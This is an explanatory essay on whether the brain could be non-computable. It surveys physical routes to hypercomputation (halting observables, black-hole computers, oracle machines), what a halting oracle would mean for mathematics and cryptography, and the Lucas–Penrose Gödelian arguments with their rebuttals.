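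By contrast, Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, argues in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) that the measurement problem probably requires new physics and that consciousness may require it too. The argument about consciousness goes back to the psychologist William James. Pain and pleasure seem well suited to steering animals away from harm and towards what they need. If consciousness had no effect on matter, evolution could not have selected these feelings for their effect on behaviour, and their suitability would be a coincidence. Kent reports "significant, if not overwhelmingly high, credence in new laws" and puts the probability of new laws connected with consciousness at 0.2.

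Kent also shows how a new law could go unnoticed among events that look random. Ten numbered balls start divided equally between two urns, and at each of twenty steps a ball picked at random moves to the other urn. The number in the first urn normally fluctuates around five. Kent then adds a rule that makes a whole sequence of moves more probable the closer that number stays to a line falling steadily from five to zero. The first urn now typically drifts towards empty, although each step still moves only one ball. A law of nature could likewise make some histories more probable than others without forbidding any particular quantum event.

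Kent concedes that known physics describes living creatures very well and that any new effects "would have to be very subtle". Kent's probabilities are one physicist's considered judgement, and Kent expects many readers to find them high. They are also not probabilities that the brain is non-computable. Kent proposes to judge rival laws partly by the length of the computer program needed to state them, and the proposal does not require the winning law to be non-computable. Kent's case shows that a serious physicist can know all the evidence for Carroll's conclusion and still reject it. Penrose's position requires a further step, which could take several forms.

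### A deterministic law that no program can follow

A universe could have exact rules and no chance, yet still not be computable. Penrose has used tiling shapes to show this. Prospect's *Fearful symmetry* reports his description of a hypothetical universe whose rules are well defined, although nobody can use them to predict what will happen.

A simplified version contains only a counter. Imagine a numbered list of every finite collection of tile shapes that can be built from equal squares. At tick *n* the counter goes up by one if copies of the shapes in collection *n* can cover an infinite floor without gaps or overlaps, and down by one otherwise. The rule fixes the counter's whole history in advance, but no Turing machine can compute that history, because no algorithm can determine for every collection whether it covers the floor. A designer can shape tiles so that each row must encode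 the tape of a Turing machine one step later than the row before. Such tiles cover the floor exactly when the machine never stops, so an algorithm for tiling would solve the halting problem.

Some ticks are easy to predict. A collection that contains a plain square obviously covers the floor, and a mathematician may find a clever proof for a harder case. But no single method predicts every tick.

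The toy universe proves that determinism does not imply computability. It is unpromising as a model for real matter, because how the counter changes at each tick depends on a fact about an infinite floor that doesn't exist in its universe. Penrose expects the real non-computable law to operate when gravity makes quantum superpositions collapse, where it would replace the pure chance of the Born rule with something more structured. Carroll replies that anyone who wants to change the Core Theory has to say exactly how its equation changes, and then show what happens to the conservation of energy and to the theory's agreement with experiment.

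### A non-computable quantity in nature

The second possibility is that nature contains the answers to a non-computable problem and an experiment can read them out. Textbook quantum mechanics seems to allow this. It represents each measurable quantity by a mathematical object called an observable, and the physicist Paul Dirac wrote in an influential textbook that every observable can in theory be measured. In *Computable functions, quantum measurements, and quantum dynamics*, Nielsen constructed an observable for which this claim is problematic.

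Nielsen numbers all computer programs and takes a system with an unlimited series of distinct states, such as a single mode of light that can contain 0, 1, 2 or any other number of photons. The "halting observable" has the value 1 for the state with *x* photons if program *x* stops when given its own number as input, and 0 if it does not. To find out whether program 5,000 stops on input 5,000, an experimenter would prepare 5,000 photons and make the measurement. Even with an imperfect apparatus, the experimenter could become as confident as they like by repeating the measurement, as long as it usually gives a result close to the right one.

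Nielsen also considers a number whose binary digits record which programs stop, like the height of the wave in the Pour-El and Richards example. Suppose some natural process always rotates a particle's spin by an angle that encodes this number. An experimenter could estimate the angle by repeating the process and counting the results. The precision improves only with the square root of the number of trials, so reaching the twentieth binary digit would take about a trillion trials. The slightest outside disturbance would also spoil the later digits. Nielsen suspects that every version using a system with finitely many basic states is fragile in this way and therefore "not physically interesting".

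Physics would have to give up little if a constant of nature were non-computable. The Core Theory takes the mass and charge of the electron from experiments, which can supply only finitely many digits. If the remaining digits formed a non-computable sequence, everything physicists have measured would be the same. A brain would likewise gain nothing from those digits unless its signals were infinitely precise.

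The halting observable is robust, but it would be hard to implement in a brain. If each character of a program takes eight binary digits, programs only twelve characters long have numbers up to about 8 × 10<sup>28</sup>. That many photons of visible light carry as much energy as seven tonnes of TNT. Encoding the number across many separate modes of light would take far fewer photons. Some physical process would still have to respond differently to programs that stop and programs that don't, and nobody has suggested what in a neuron could do that.

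### Unlimited time near a rotating black hole

A computer could solve the halting problem without any new physical law if it could run forever and someone could wait for the result. General relativity appears to permit this, because two people who travel by different routes between the same events can measure very different amounts of time. In a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, a computer can run forever by its own clock, while an observer takes only a finite time to reach a point that signals from anywhere on the computer's path can also reach. The computer runs a program and sends a flash of light if the program stops. An observer who reaches that point without having seen a flash knows that the program never stops.

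Etesi and Németi's *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times* describes such an arrangement around a rotating black hole. The computer stays outside in a stable circular orbit while the observer falls in. Rotating black holes have an outer horizon, from which nothing can return, and a deeper inner horizon. According to Einstein's equations, the observer reaches the inner horizon after a finite time on their own watch, and by then light from the computer's whole infinite future can have reached them. With the right angular momentum, the observer misses the ring-shaped singularity further in. The scheme does not work if the black hole is not rotating.

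The inner horizon is probably unstable. Flashes sent over an endless time have to arrive during the observer's last moments before reaching the inner horizon, so each arrives with a higher frequency and more energy than the one before. The same happens to any stray light that falls in, and physicists widely expect the accumulated energy to wreck the inner horizon before anyone can reach it. The computer also needs an endless supply of energy and memory, but the matter within its reach is finite. If Stephen Hawking was right that black holes slowly evaporate, the black hole would not last for ever.

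Timpson (2004), in *Quantum Information Theory and The Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, raises related questions about whether the machine would survive, whether the signal would arrive intact and whether such spacetimes are physically possible. Etesi and Németi avoid some of these objections by arguing only that classical general relativity permits the computation, setting aside whether our universe has the resources for it.

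None of this could help a brain, because time would have to pass at extremely different rates in different parts of it. On Earth, a clock at the top of the head runs faster than one ten centimetres lower, but gains less than thirty billionths of a second over an eighty-year life.

### A mind outside physics that moves matter

Someone might instead deny that ordinary matter alone produces thought. In the tradition of René Descartes, a non-physical mind receives information from the brain and affects the brain in return. If that mind did something non-computable, the brain would too, because the mind would be moving the brain's matter.

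Carroll considers two ways the push might work. The mind could change the mass or charge of particles in the brain, which would change the rate of chemical reactions there. But changing a particle's mass changes its energy, so energy would appear or disappear unless the mind had its own store of energy to offset the change. Alternatively, the mind could change the probabilities of quantum events. The probability of a result would then depend on the mental state as well as on the wave function, and laboratory equipment with no mind attached would show nothing unusual. Carroll accepts that such a rule is imaginable but calls it a "wild modification of conventional physics". A proper theory would have to define the mental states and describe how they change and how much they shift the probabilities.

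Some philosophers prefer to attribute mental properties to matter itself instead of adding a separate mind. Carroll objects that physicists know how many states an electron has, because the number affects how often electrons scatter off other particles. If each electron could also be either happy or sad, collider experiments would have revealed the extra states. If all electrons are permanently happy, their happiness makes no difference to what they do.

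Non-physical minds and non-computable minds are separate hypotheses, and evidence for one would not establish the other. A non-physical mind that had no effect on matter would require no change to physics, but it would also leave the brain's behaviour computable. A mind that did affect matter could still be computable. If its decisions followed rules that a clerk could apply, a program could simulate the mind and the brain together.

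### Could anyone test a theory with non-computable predictions?

Robert Geroch and James Hartle argued in the 1980s that scientists could check a non-computable law of nature. *Computability and Physical Theories* (Geroch and Hartle, 2018) describes an imaginary theory predicting that an experiment will yield the number *K*. If every program, together with its input, is assigned a number *n*, then *K* is the sum of 3<sup>−n</sup> over all the programs that eventually stop. Like Nielsen's number, *K* has a definite value but is non-computable.

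Experimenters would test the theory as usual, by measuring the quantity and comparing it with the prediction. To calculate *K* to within 0.1, a theorist has to find out whether each of the first two programs stops. For an accuracy of 0.01 the theorist has to check the first four, and for 0.001 the first six. The early cases may be simple, but eventually the list will include a program that stops only if some famous conjecture is false. The theorist then can't calculate the next decimal place until someone settles the conjecture. Geroch and Hartle conclude that prediction "would never become routine". They consider this undesirable but "merely an inconvenience".

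A computer could even do some of the testing. It can run all the programs side by side and keep a running total of the terms for those that have stopped. The total rises towards *K* and never passes it, so a measured value clearly below the total would refute the theory. A value that seems too high is harder to interpret, because a program that has run for years may still stop and raise the total.

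Geroch and Hartle call a number measurable if a technician could obtain it to any accuracy from raw materials by following finite instructions. This excludes, for example, two rods that somebody has cut so that their lengths have the ratio *K*, because the number would come from whoever cut the rods and measuring it would teach us nothing about the laws of nature. The definition is a useful standard for claims about brains, because a non-computable answer is evidence of a non-computable law only if nobody put the answer in beforehand.

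They also found a possible real example of a non-computable theory. One approach to quantum gravity makes predictions by averaging over all possible shapes of spacetime, which it builds from four-dimensional counterparts of triangles. To count each shape once, a computer would have to recognise when two constructions have the same shape, and mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can do this in every case. Geroch and Hartle stress that the predictions could still be computable, since another method might avoid the comparison or the final theory might be quite different. Hartle (2018) wrote in *Essays* that "not that much would be changed" in physics if a theory were non-computable.

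### Can computability be a reason to reject a law?

Nielsen took the halting observable as a reason to restrict quantum mechanics. Measuring it would provide a procedure for solving the halting problem, which would contradict the Church–Turing thesis. Nielsen thought the thesis essentially correct and concluded that nobody can perform the measurement, even in principle. On this view, physicists can use computer science to determine which parts of their mathematics correspond to possible experiments.

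Timpson objects that the Church–Turing thesis is about what a clerk can calculate, so neither the thesis nor the evidence for it bears on what a physical system might do. Timpson adds that measuring the halting observable would not provide a usable procedure. Different instruments could examine the same photon states but assign different patterns of 0s and 1s to them, and an experimenter would already have to know the halting function to pick the one that measures the halting observable. *Measurability and Computability*, another reply to Nielsen, also argues that the halting observable is measurable without any conflict with the thesis.

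Nielsen had partly anticipated the problem of the shelf. An experimenter could run many programs for a long time and reject any instrument that made a mistake, for example by assigning 0 to a program that then stopped. If one instrument kept passing, physicists could eventually accept as a law of nature that it computes the halting function, relying on induction as they do for every other law. But infinitely many wrong patterns agree with the right one on any finite set of checks, so passing them would never prove the law.

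Timpson is right about the thesis that Nielsen used. The claim that would exclude the measurement is the physical computability thesis, whose truth is the point in dispute. Nielsen also saw that it would be better to prove, within known physics, that some universal machine can simulate every finite system, but was not convinced that quantum computers could do this. Until someone supplies such a proof, the long success of computable laws is a good reason to think a non-computable law unlikely, but not to ignore an experiment that seemed to reveal one.

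### What each departure would leave alone

Engineers still use Newton's theory of gravity to send rockets to the Moon, although Einstein's has replaced it as the deeper account. Physicists could likewise keep using the Core Theory wherever experimenters have already checked it, because a non-computable law would have to give the same results there. How much else survived would depend on how the new law differed from the Core Theory.

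| Departure | What physicists would have to give up | What they could keep |
|---|---|---|
| A force that depends on how matter is arranged | Locality in large, complex structures | All results for small numbers of particles |
| A non-computable law of collapse | The Born rule's pure chance, at least in some systems | The equation for undisturbed quantum states, and with it the theory of chemical bonds |
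| A non-computable constant | The hope of a formula that gives its value | Every present equation |
| A measurable halting observable | The physical computability thesis | The mathematics of quantum mechanics, which already contains the observable |
| A computer orbiting a black hole | The expectation that inner horizons are unstable, and limits on energy and memory | Everything known about weak gravity, and so about brains |
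| A mind that moves matter | The conservation of energy or the Born rule, inside brains | The physics of everything without a mind |

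## What would change in computer science, and what would not?

If an experiment showed that no Turing machine can simulate a brain, every theorem about Turing machines would still be true, because the theorems follow from the definition of a Turing machine, which a discovery about neurons cannot change. Geometry has a similar case. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no method using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge can divide every angle into three equal parts. A straightedge with two marks on it makes this possible, but that does not refute Wantzel, because his proof is about unmarked ones.

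Logicians' vocabulary can hide this restriction. Hilbert's tenth problem is to find a general method for telling whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Martin Davis, who helped prove that no Turing machine can do this, described the problem as "known to be unsolvable". The philosopher Toby Ord objected that the proof does not exclude some other physical device that could solve it. Davis (2004), in *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation*, answered that "unsolvable" is just customary shorthand for "recursively unsolvable", which means unsolvable by a Turing machine.

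The Church-Turing thesis would also stand. It concerns people who follow rules without using insight, so a mathematician with non-computable insight would not be a counterexample.

### Turing's oracle machines

Computability theory has included devices more powerful than ordinary Turing machines since Turing's doctoral thesis, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938). Turing added one operation to an ordinary machine. The machine writes a question on its tape and enters a special state. An oracle then moves it into one of two other states, depending on whether the answer is yes or no, and the program continues. Turing did not explain how the oracle works, except to say that it "cannot be a machine".

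The simplest oracle solves the halting problem for ordinary programs. A machine with this oracle can compute many functions that no Turing machine can, but it cannot solve its own halting problem, because the oracle covers only ordinary programs and not programs that consult it. Suppose a program H, which consults the oracle, could determine whether any oracle-consulting program halts. A programmer could then write a program that runs H on its own code and does the opposite of H's answer, just as in the proof for ordinary programs. Turing used a stronger oracle and noted that the argument "may be taken over directly" from his 1936 paper.

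A second oracle could solve the halting problem for machines that have the first, but machines with the second oracle would need a third, and so on without end. The first oracle can determine whether a program stops on one particular input, but determining whether it stops on every input requires the second. A search program could go through the inputs one by one, looking for one on which the program never stops, but it would have to consult the first oracle about each input, and the first oracle cannot answer questions about programs that consult it. According to Davis's 2006 paper *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, logicians have been studying such degrees of non-computability since the 1940s.

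### The idea of a machine that can do everything

A non-computable brain would refute the physical computability thesis, because a brain is a finite physical system. It would also undermine the belief that one universal machine, with the right program, can do whatever any device can. A well-known logic textbook by George Boolos and Richard Jeffrey calls certain functions "uncomputable by any past, present, or future real machine". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is trivially true if "uncomputable" means no clerk could calculate the function by rote. But a casual reader will mistake it for a limit on all machines.

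Copeland and Shagrir also discuss the more modest thesis that a Turing machine could compute any function that a physical system computes. If the non-computable wave of Pour-El and Richards occurred in nature, it would refute the physical computability thesis but not the modest one, because people don't normally regard a spreading wave as a computation. The same might be true of a non-computable process in the brain. Computer scientists would then have to accept that some matter cannot be simulated, but they might not gain a new kind of computer.

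### One question for Goldbach, 128 for a secret key

A usable halting oracle would change far more. It could be a box that takes the text of any ordinary program, along with its input, and within a second lights a green lamp if the program will eventually stop or a red lamp if it will run forever.

The box could settle Goldbach's conjecture with one question. A mathematician would give it a program that checks the even numbers above two in order and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. At 10, for example, the program finds 3 + 7 and moves on to 12. A red lamp would mean that the program never stops, so the conjecture is true. A green lamp would mean that the conjecture is false and the program would eventually find a counterexample.

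Mathematicians have tried to settle the conjecture since 1742. According to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), an AI model proved a weaker version in September 2026. In this version the two numbers need not be prime, but each must have an odd number of prime factors, so 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 is allowed. The original conjecture was still open in early December.

The box would be useful only if the program were correct. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, for example, Karazoupis (2026) wrote a statement for the proof checker Lean that looked like Goldbach's conjecture, but replaced an exact equation with a subtraction that gives zero whenever the true result would be negative. The primes 3 and 3 then passed as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards, and the checker accepted the proof. A search program with this mistake would run for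 ever, so the lamp would be red whether or not the conjecture was true.

The second example is about encryption, which usually depends on there being too many keys to try. A key of 128 binary digits has 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, possible values. A computer that tried a trillion of them every second would need about 10<sup>19</sup> years to try them all. But suppose an attacker has the box and knows part of a message in both its original and encrypted forms. The attacker writes a program that does the following:

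1. Try the keys in order until one of them turns the known text into its encrypted form.
2. If the first digit of that key is 1, stop.
3. If it is 0, go into an endless loop.

The attacker never runs this program. A green lamp means the first digit of the key is 1, and a red lamp means it is 0. The attacker then changes the program to test the second digit, then the third, and has the whole key after 128 questions, or about two minutes. The known text must be long enough that only one key fits it. For a cipher that encrypts 128 digits at a time, two blocks are almost certainly enough.

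An ordinary computer could also find the key eventually, because the number of keys is finite. The box's only advantage here is speed, which the definition of an oracle does not guarantee. A box that took 10<sup>19</sup> years to answer would still solve the halting problem, but it would be useless to a codebreaker. A fast box would break every system in which an attacker can recognise the right key by testing it, including the public-key methods that protect websites.

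The one-time pad, in which the sender uses a random key as long as the message and never reuses it, would remain secure. For example, each letter of the key can set how far to shift the matching letter of the message through the alphabet, with A meaning no shift. If the encrypted message is QZK, the original is YES if the key was SVS, but NAY if the key was DZM. Every other three-letter string is also possible with some key, and all keys are equally likely. An attacker can't write a program that recognises the right key, because nothing in the encrypted message distinguishes it from the others, and the box can't supply that missing information. The box would help if the sender had used a program to generate the pad from a short secret number. An attacker who knew a long enough stretch of the original message could then use the box to recover that number one digit at a time.

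The same trick could find proofs. A program can list all possible proofs from a given set of axioms and stop if it finds one of Goldbach's conjecture. If the lamp is green, a proof exists, and further questions would reveal it one binary digit at a time. A proof a million characters long would take about eight million questions, or roughly three months at one question per second. Software companies could use the box to check whether any input makes a program crash. They would submit a second program that tries every input in parallel and stops at the first crash.

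Some conjectures can't be settled by a single question of this kind. One example is the conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, like 11 and 13. A program can look for the next pair, but it could never find anything that would refute the conjecture and make it stop. Turing's original oracle was designed for questions like this, about whether something happens infinitely often.

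Turing listed the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are distributed, among the problems that such an oracle could settle. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the mathematician Alpöge and the AI model Claude proved it without an oracle in November 2026, in about 17 million lines of code. This doesn't conflict with anything Turing proved. An ordinary computer can find a proof of any theorem that has one, but no Turing machine has a single method that works for every program.

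### A non-computable brain might not provide an oracle

The discovery that the brain is non-computable would not necessarily lead to all this. A halting oracle has to compute one particular function, and most non-computable processes would not compute it. Richard Friedberg proved in 1957 that some problems are too hard for any Turing machine but easier than the halting problem. A device that solved one of them would be a hypercomputer, but nobody could use it to solve the halting problem. Copeland suggests that the physics of the mind might be at one of these intermediate levels. This would fit much of what Penrose says, since he does not claim that people can solve every case of the halting problem.

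A brain process that solved the halting problem might still be useless as an oracle if nobody could query it. People cannot work out a secret key from an encrypted message just by thinking about it, and Goldbach's conjecture has been open for more than 280 years, so if human brains contain such a process, people don't have general access to it.

### Why quantum computers are a different case

Quantum computers challenge a claim about speed, the extended Church-Turing thesis. They are not evidence that machines can already go beyond Turing's limits, as people sometimes suggest. In Andrew Yao's version of the thesis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, if some device computes a function in *T* steps, a Turing machine can do it in at most *T*<sup>k</sup> steps, where *k* is a fixed number for each problem. With *k* = 3, a thousand steps could become at most a billion, far fewer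 than 2<sup>1000</sup>, which has 302 digits. If Yao's thesis is true, engineers who want more efficient computers need only build better versions of the existing kind.

The difficulty for the thesis is that simulating quantum systems can take a great deal of memory and time. A direct simulation of *n* qubits, the two-state units of a quantum computer, stores 2<sup>n</sup> complex numbers, one for each combination of qubit states. At 16 bytes per number, 30 qubits take about 17 gigabytes, which fits in a good desktop computer. Fifty qubits take about 18 million gigabytes, and every extra qubit doubles the amount. A quantum computer can act on one qubit in a single step, but to simulate that step, an ordinary computer may have to change all 2<sup>n</sup> numbers.

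A program can save memory by taking more time. Suppose each step of the quantum computer splits a combination into at most two others. After *m* steps, at most 2<sup>m</sup> routes lead from the starting combination to a given result. The program can follow the routes one at a time and add the contribution of each to a running total. It needs to store only the total and its place in the list of routes, though the number of routes may be enormous. Once it has finished, it can calculate the probability of the result to any accuracy. So a quantum computer cannot compute any function that a Turing machine can't.

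The best-known possible counterexample to the extended thesis is Peter Shor's quantum method for factoring large numbers into primes, which is much faster than any known method for ordinary computers. Copeland and Shagrir report that the counterexample is controversial, partly because some computer scientists doubt that the quantum computer it requires is physically reasonable. Also, nobody has proved that ordinary computers must be slow at factoring.

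The best general quantum search method would need about 2<sup>64</sup>, or 18 billion billion, steps to find the 128-digit key, while the imaginary box needs 128 questions. If the brain were a quantum computer, simulating it might be hopelessly slow, but the brain would still be computable.

### What would follow for artificial intelligence

If human thought depends on something non-computable, programs for ordinary computers are limited in what they can do. The limit applies to neural networks as much as to hand-written rules, because neural networks run on chips that do arithmetic a clerk could do by hand. More processors, memory or training data would not remove it.

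However, no fixed test could reveal such a limit, because a program can store the right answers to any finite set of questions. Some program even contains everything one person will ever say and do in response to the world, though finding that program might be impossible in practice. An AI system's success or failure at a particular task would therefore not show whether the limit exists.

As Penrose allows, engineers might get round the limit by building a device that uses whatever physical process the brain uses. Copeland thinks engineers might one day use non-computable processes, if any exist, as the oracle in an oracle machine. If people could already answer non-computable questions reliably, an ordinary computer could send them the questions it could not handle, and the computer and the people would together be an oracle machine.

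Copeland also argues that a non-computable mind could still be a kind of program. The brain might be an oracle machine, which follows a finite list of instructions even though one of its basic operations is non-computable. Searle's Chinese room argument would not apply to such a program, because the argument depends on a man carrying out every step by hand, and nobody could carry out the oracle's step by rote. Computational functionalism could then be true even if no ordinary computer could have a mind, because the computations needed for a mind would include some that an ordinary computer cannot perform.

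### Is hypercomputation a myth?

Copeland and the philosopher Diane Proudfoot introduced the term "hypercomputation" and argued that scientists should take the possibility seriously. In *Introduction to Hypercomputation* (2000), they wrote that the search for a physical, chemical or biological oracle was "getting under way". They thought the search could lead to one of the most important advances in the history of computing, but called this "a big if" and accepted that it might come to nothing. They also mentioned speculation that the brain is a natural hypercomputer.

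A year earlier, in *Scientific American*, they had described an oracle that stores the answers to the halting problem as the exact amount of electricity in a capacitor. The mathematician Andrew Hodges, a biographer of Turing, thought this ludicrous. In *Machines and Oracles*, he objected that electric charge comes in whole units, so counting it gives a whole number. If the quantity is treated as continuous, it has no exact value, any more than a cloud has an exact width. The scheme needs infinite precision, because a computable number can match a non-computable one to any finite number of digits. Hodges also saw no reason why a physical object should happen to contain the answers for one arbitrary way of numbering programs.

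Davis attacked the hypercomputation movement in *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, but he did not think hypercomputation was impossible. In a 1958 textbook he had asked how anyone could rule out being presented with a hypercomputational oracle one day, and in 2004 he gave computation near a black hole as an example of the sort of discovery that hypercomputation would require. But he argued that Turing's model covers every device engineers could build under the known laws of physics, so "the burden of proof lies heavily" on those who expect more. Ord thought neither side deserved the benefit of the doubt, and compared the idea of a hypercomputational universe to that of curved space before general relativity.

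Davis also argued that nobody could be sure a hypercomputer was genuine. In his 2006 article, he imagined engineers unveiling a machine and guaranteeing that it would print a non-computable sequence of numbers. The audience would see only finitely many numbers however long it watched, and no finite set of results can prove the claim, as with Nielsen's halting observable. Davis conceded that this does not rule out such machines, but he thought it counted against their being useful.

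That last step isn't justified, because users can check some of an oracle's answers. A box that kept recovering secret keys would be extremely useful, and anyone could test each key by decrypting a message with it. These successes would not prove that the box was a hypercomputer, since a very fast ordinary computer could do the same, but the box would be useful either way. Davis's argument about the burden of proof is stronger, given how well computable laws describe the matter available to engineers and brains.

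The two sides also disagree about the history of the oracle machine. Copeland and Proudfoot present it as Turing's forgotten idea for a more powerful computer. Davis and Hodges reply that it was an abstract tool for classifying problems and that logicians never forgot it. Davis and Hodges have the better case about Turing's intentions, since he said that the oracle could not be a machine and never suggested how to build one. Copeland agrees that Turing's purpose was to classify mathematical problems, but points out that Turing's universal machine also began as an abstraction, and engineers later built computers based on it.

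In *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, Davis wrote that there is every reason to believe that brains execute algorithms, but that whether they do anything else "remains unknown". He preferred the view that they do nothing else, because it is simpler.

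## Do Gödel's theorems show that mathematicians surpass every computer?

People who think that brains do more than execute algorithms usually rely on an argument from logic. In 1931 Gödel proved that no fixed set of axioms and rules can prove every truth about the whole numbers. Lucas and Penrose argue that mathematicians can recognise truths that any such set of rules misses, so their thinking can't consist of following rules. Penrose (1996) recalls that he had been close to the view that thinking is computation. Learning the details of Gödel's theorem in a Cambridge lecture course in 1952–53 changed his mind.

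### The two incompleteness theorems

A formal system consists of axioms, which are its starting assumptions, and rules for deriving further statements from them. Peano arithmetic, the standard example, has axioms about zero, adding one, addition, multiplication and proof by induction. Gödel's theorems apply to a system F that meets three conditions. F must be consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its negation. A machine must be able to check whether a supposed proof in F obeys the rules. And F must contain enough arithmetic; Peano arithmetic has more than enough.

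By the first theorem, if F is consistent, there is a true statement about whole numbers, G(F), that F cannot prove. Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, which turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. He then built G(F) so that it amounts to "no number encodes a proof of G(F)". If F proved G(F), some number would encode the proof. F could confirm this by calculation, so it would also prove the negation of G(F), and a consistent system cannot prove both. So F has no proof of G(F). That is what G(F) states, so G(F) is true.

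The second theorem is that F cannot prove its own consistency, expressed as "no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1". Peano arithmetic can formalize the reasoning in the last paragraph, so F can prove "if F is consistent, then G(F) is true". If F could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G(F), which the first theorem rules out.

A consistent system can still prove falsehoods. For example, someone could add the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic. This axiom is false, but the new system is consistent, because Peano arithmetic cannot refute the axiom. Logicians therefore also use two stronger conditions. A system is 1-consistent if every program that it proves to stop does stop, and it is sound if everything it proves is true.

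Penrose prefers a version of the first theorem that is about programs. It concerns a program A that takes another program and an input, and stops only if that program runs for ever on that input. As in the proof about the halting problem, a programmer can write a program K that runs A on K itself and stops if A stops. K runs for ever, and so does A. Anyone who trusts A therefore knows that K runs for ever, which A cannot establish. *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (Feferman, 1995) confirms that this version is equivalent to the part of Gödel's theorem that Penrose needs.

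### How Lucas and Penrose argue

The argument of Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, has five steps:

1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic works by definite rules, so it corresponds to a formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and contains simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence that the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A human mind can see that the Gödel sentence is true.
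4. So the machine is not an adequate model of the mind.
5. The same applies to every machine that anyone specifies, so the mind is not a machine.

Lucas describes the dispute as a game in which a mechanist specifies a machine and Lucas points out its Gödel sentence. The mechanist can add that sentence as a new axiom, but this makes a different machine with a Gödel sentence of its own. Even a machine that adds its Gödel sentences automatically has one that it will never prove. Turing had objected in 1950 that a person can beat only one machine at a time this way, never all of them at once. Lucas replied that beating one is enough, because anyone who says the mind is a machine must mean a particular machine.

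Penrose's version in *The Emperor's New Mind* is about what mathematicians have in common:

1. Mathematicians can convince one another by proof, so they share a standard of mathematical truth.
2. Suppose they apply this standard by following an algorithm.
3. If they could know that the algorithm was sound, they would know that its Gödel sentence was true, although the algorithm cannot establish this. It would then not be their whole standard.
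4. So the algorithm must be one whose soundness they cannot know.
5. But mathematicians build proofs from steps that they can see to be correct, and don't rely on rules that they cannot understand.
6. So they do not judge truth by following an algorithm.

The first four steps are fairly safe. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind who reviewed Penrose's second book on the subject, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), accepts that if a sound formal system had our reasoning powers, we could not know that it was sound. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) does not see this as a threat to artificial intelligence. The argument against computation depends on the fifth step, as Lucas's argument depends on his third.

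### What the mathematician actually knows

Gödel's reasoning shows that if F is consistent, G(F) is true. F proves this conditional too, so the mathematician has no advantage yet. The mathematician has to know that F is consistent to conclude that G(F) is true.

Recognising that a machine is consistent can be arbitrarily difficult. Imagine a machine that prints theorems of Peano arithmetic and, between theorems, checks even numbers for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. If it finds one, it prints "0 = 1". The machine's Gödel sentence is true only if its output is consistent, and its output is consistent only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Lucas therefore could not know that the Gödel sentence was true without settling the conjecture. The same construction works with any other program in place of the search, so a person who could always recognise a consistent machine could solve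 the halting problem.

Applying Gödel's recipe to every machine leads to contradictions, so Lucas cannot defend his argument by saying that he only has to apply the recipe. Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, presents a result from the logician Stanisław Krajewski about any mechanical recipe that gives, for each machine with consistent output, a sentence the machine does not print. Because the recipe is mechanical, some machine prints every sentence the recipe gives. These sentences must be inconsistent with one another, because otherwise the recipe would give a sentence that this machine does not print. Lucas could avoid this by applying the recipe only to consistent machines, but no mechanical test identifies them. If he claims that he can identify them anyway, he assumes what he set out to prove.

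Lucas saw part of the problem and answered that a machine offered as a model of the mind is consistent "provided we are". But this answer requires him to know that the mechanist has found the right machine. *Non-Computability of Human Intelligence* (Savelyev, 2018) illustrates the difficulty with a conversation. An experimenter gives a person the text of a program T and says that T computes everything the person will print. The person replies that they are sound, so T must be sound and G(T) must be true. The experimenter then asks whether the person will print G(T), since T only has to match what the person prints. The person has no basis for printing it, because the experimenter may be wrong about T.

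The philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that Gödel's theorems allow a person to be a machine, provided that the person cannot work out which one. Chalmers adds that even a brain scan revealing the right program would not produce a contradiction. The person would have learned from evidence outside the formal system that the system was consistent, and Gödel's theorem restricts only what the system can prove from its own axioms.

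### Can a machine escape by making mistakes?

Gödel's theorems apply only to consistent systems, and people contradict themselves. Turing pointed out in a 1947 lecture that such theorems restrict only machines that never make mistakes and don't limit how intelligent a fallible machine can be.

For example, a program can go through all programs and announce that each one will run for ever. It also runs them all side by side, and when one of them stops, it withdraws the announcement about that one. It eventually withdraws every false announcement and no true one, so the announcements that survive are exactly the truths about which programs run for ever. No Turing machine could print that list without ever making a mistake. However, nobody can tell at any given moment which of the remaining announcements will survive. Gödel's original theorem does not limit this program, because its complete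 output contains falsehoods and no machine can list the survivors.

Lucas reports that the philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested in conversation that people are machines with inconsistent rules. In standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, so an inconsistent machine can prove anything, including its own Gödel sentence. Lucas answered that human inconsistencies "are mistakes rather than set policies". He argued that we give up a belief when we notice that it leads to a contradiction, and that we are not prepared to assert just anything. He also considered an inconsistent machine that avoids contradicting itself, for instance by rejecting the longer of two conflicting proofs. He objected that such a machine would sometimes accept a form of argument and sometimes reject it, for no good reason.

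These are reasonable answers to Putnam. But Lucas also wrote that a fallible, self-correcting machine "would still be subject to Goedel's results". The program that withdraws its announcements is a counterexample, at least for the theorems Gödel proved.

Penrose agrees that individual mathematicians often make errors. But his argument is about what they could recognise in principle, since they can correct their errors by checking them against an ideal standard of proof. He warns that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, all the science that depends on it would collapse. He also asks how mathematicians could strive towards a standard that no computer can capture if they were computers themselves.

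Each step of the program that withdraws its announcements is computable, but its announcements come ever closer to a list that no computer can print. So even if the ideal standard of mathematical truth is non-computable, the brains that work towards it need not be. The warning about science is also too strong, because engineers can rely on a well-checked theorem to build a bridge even if mathematicians will one day accept a false theorem about something else.

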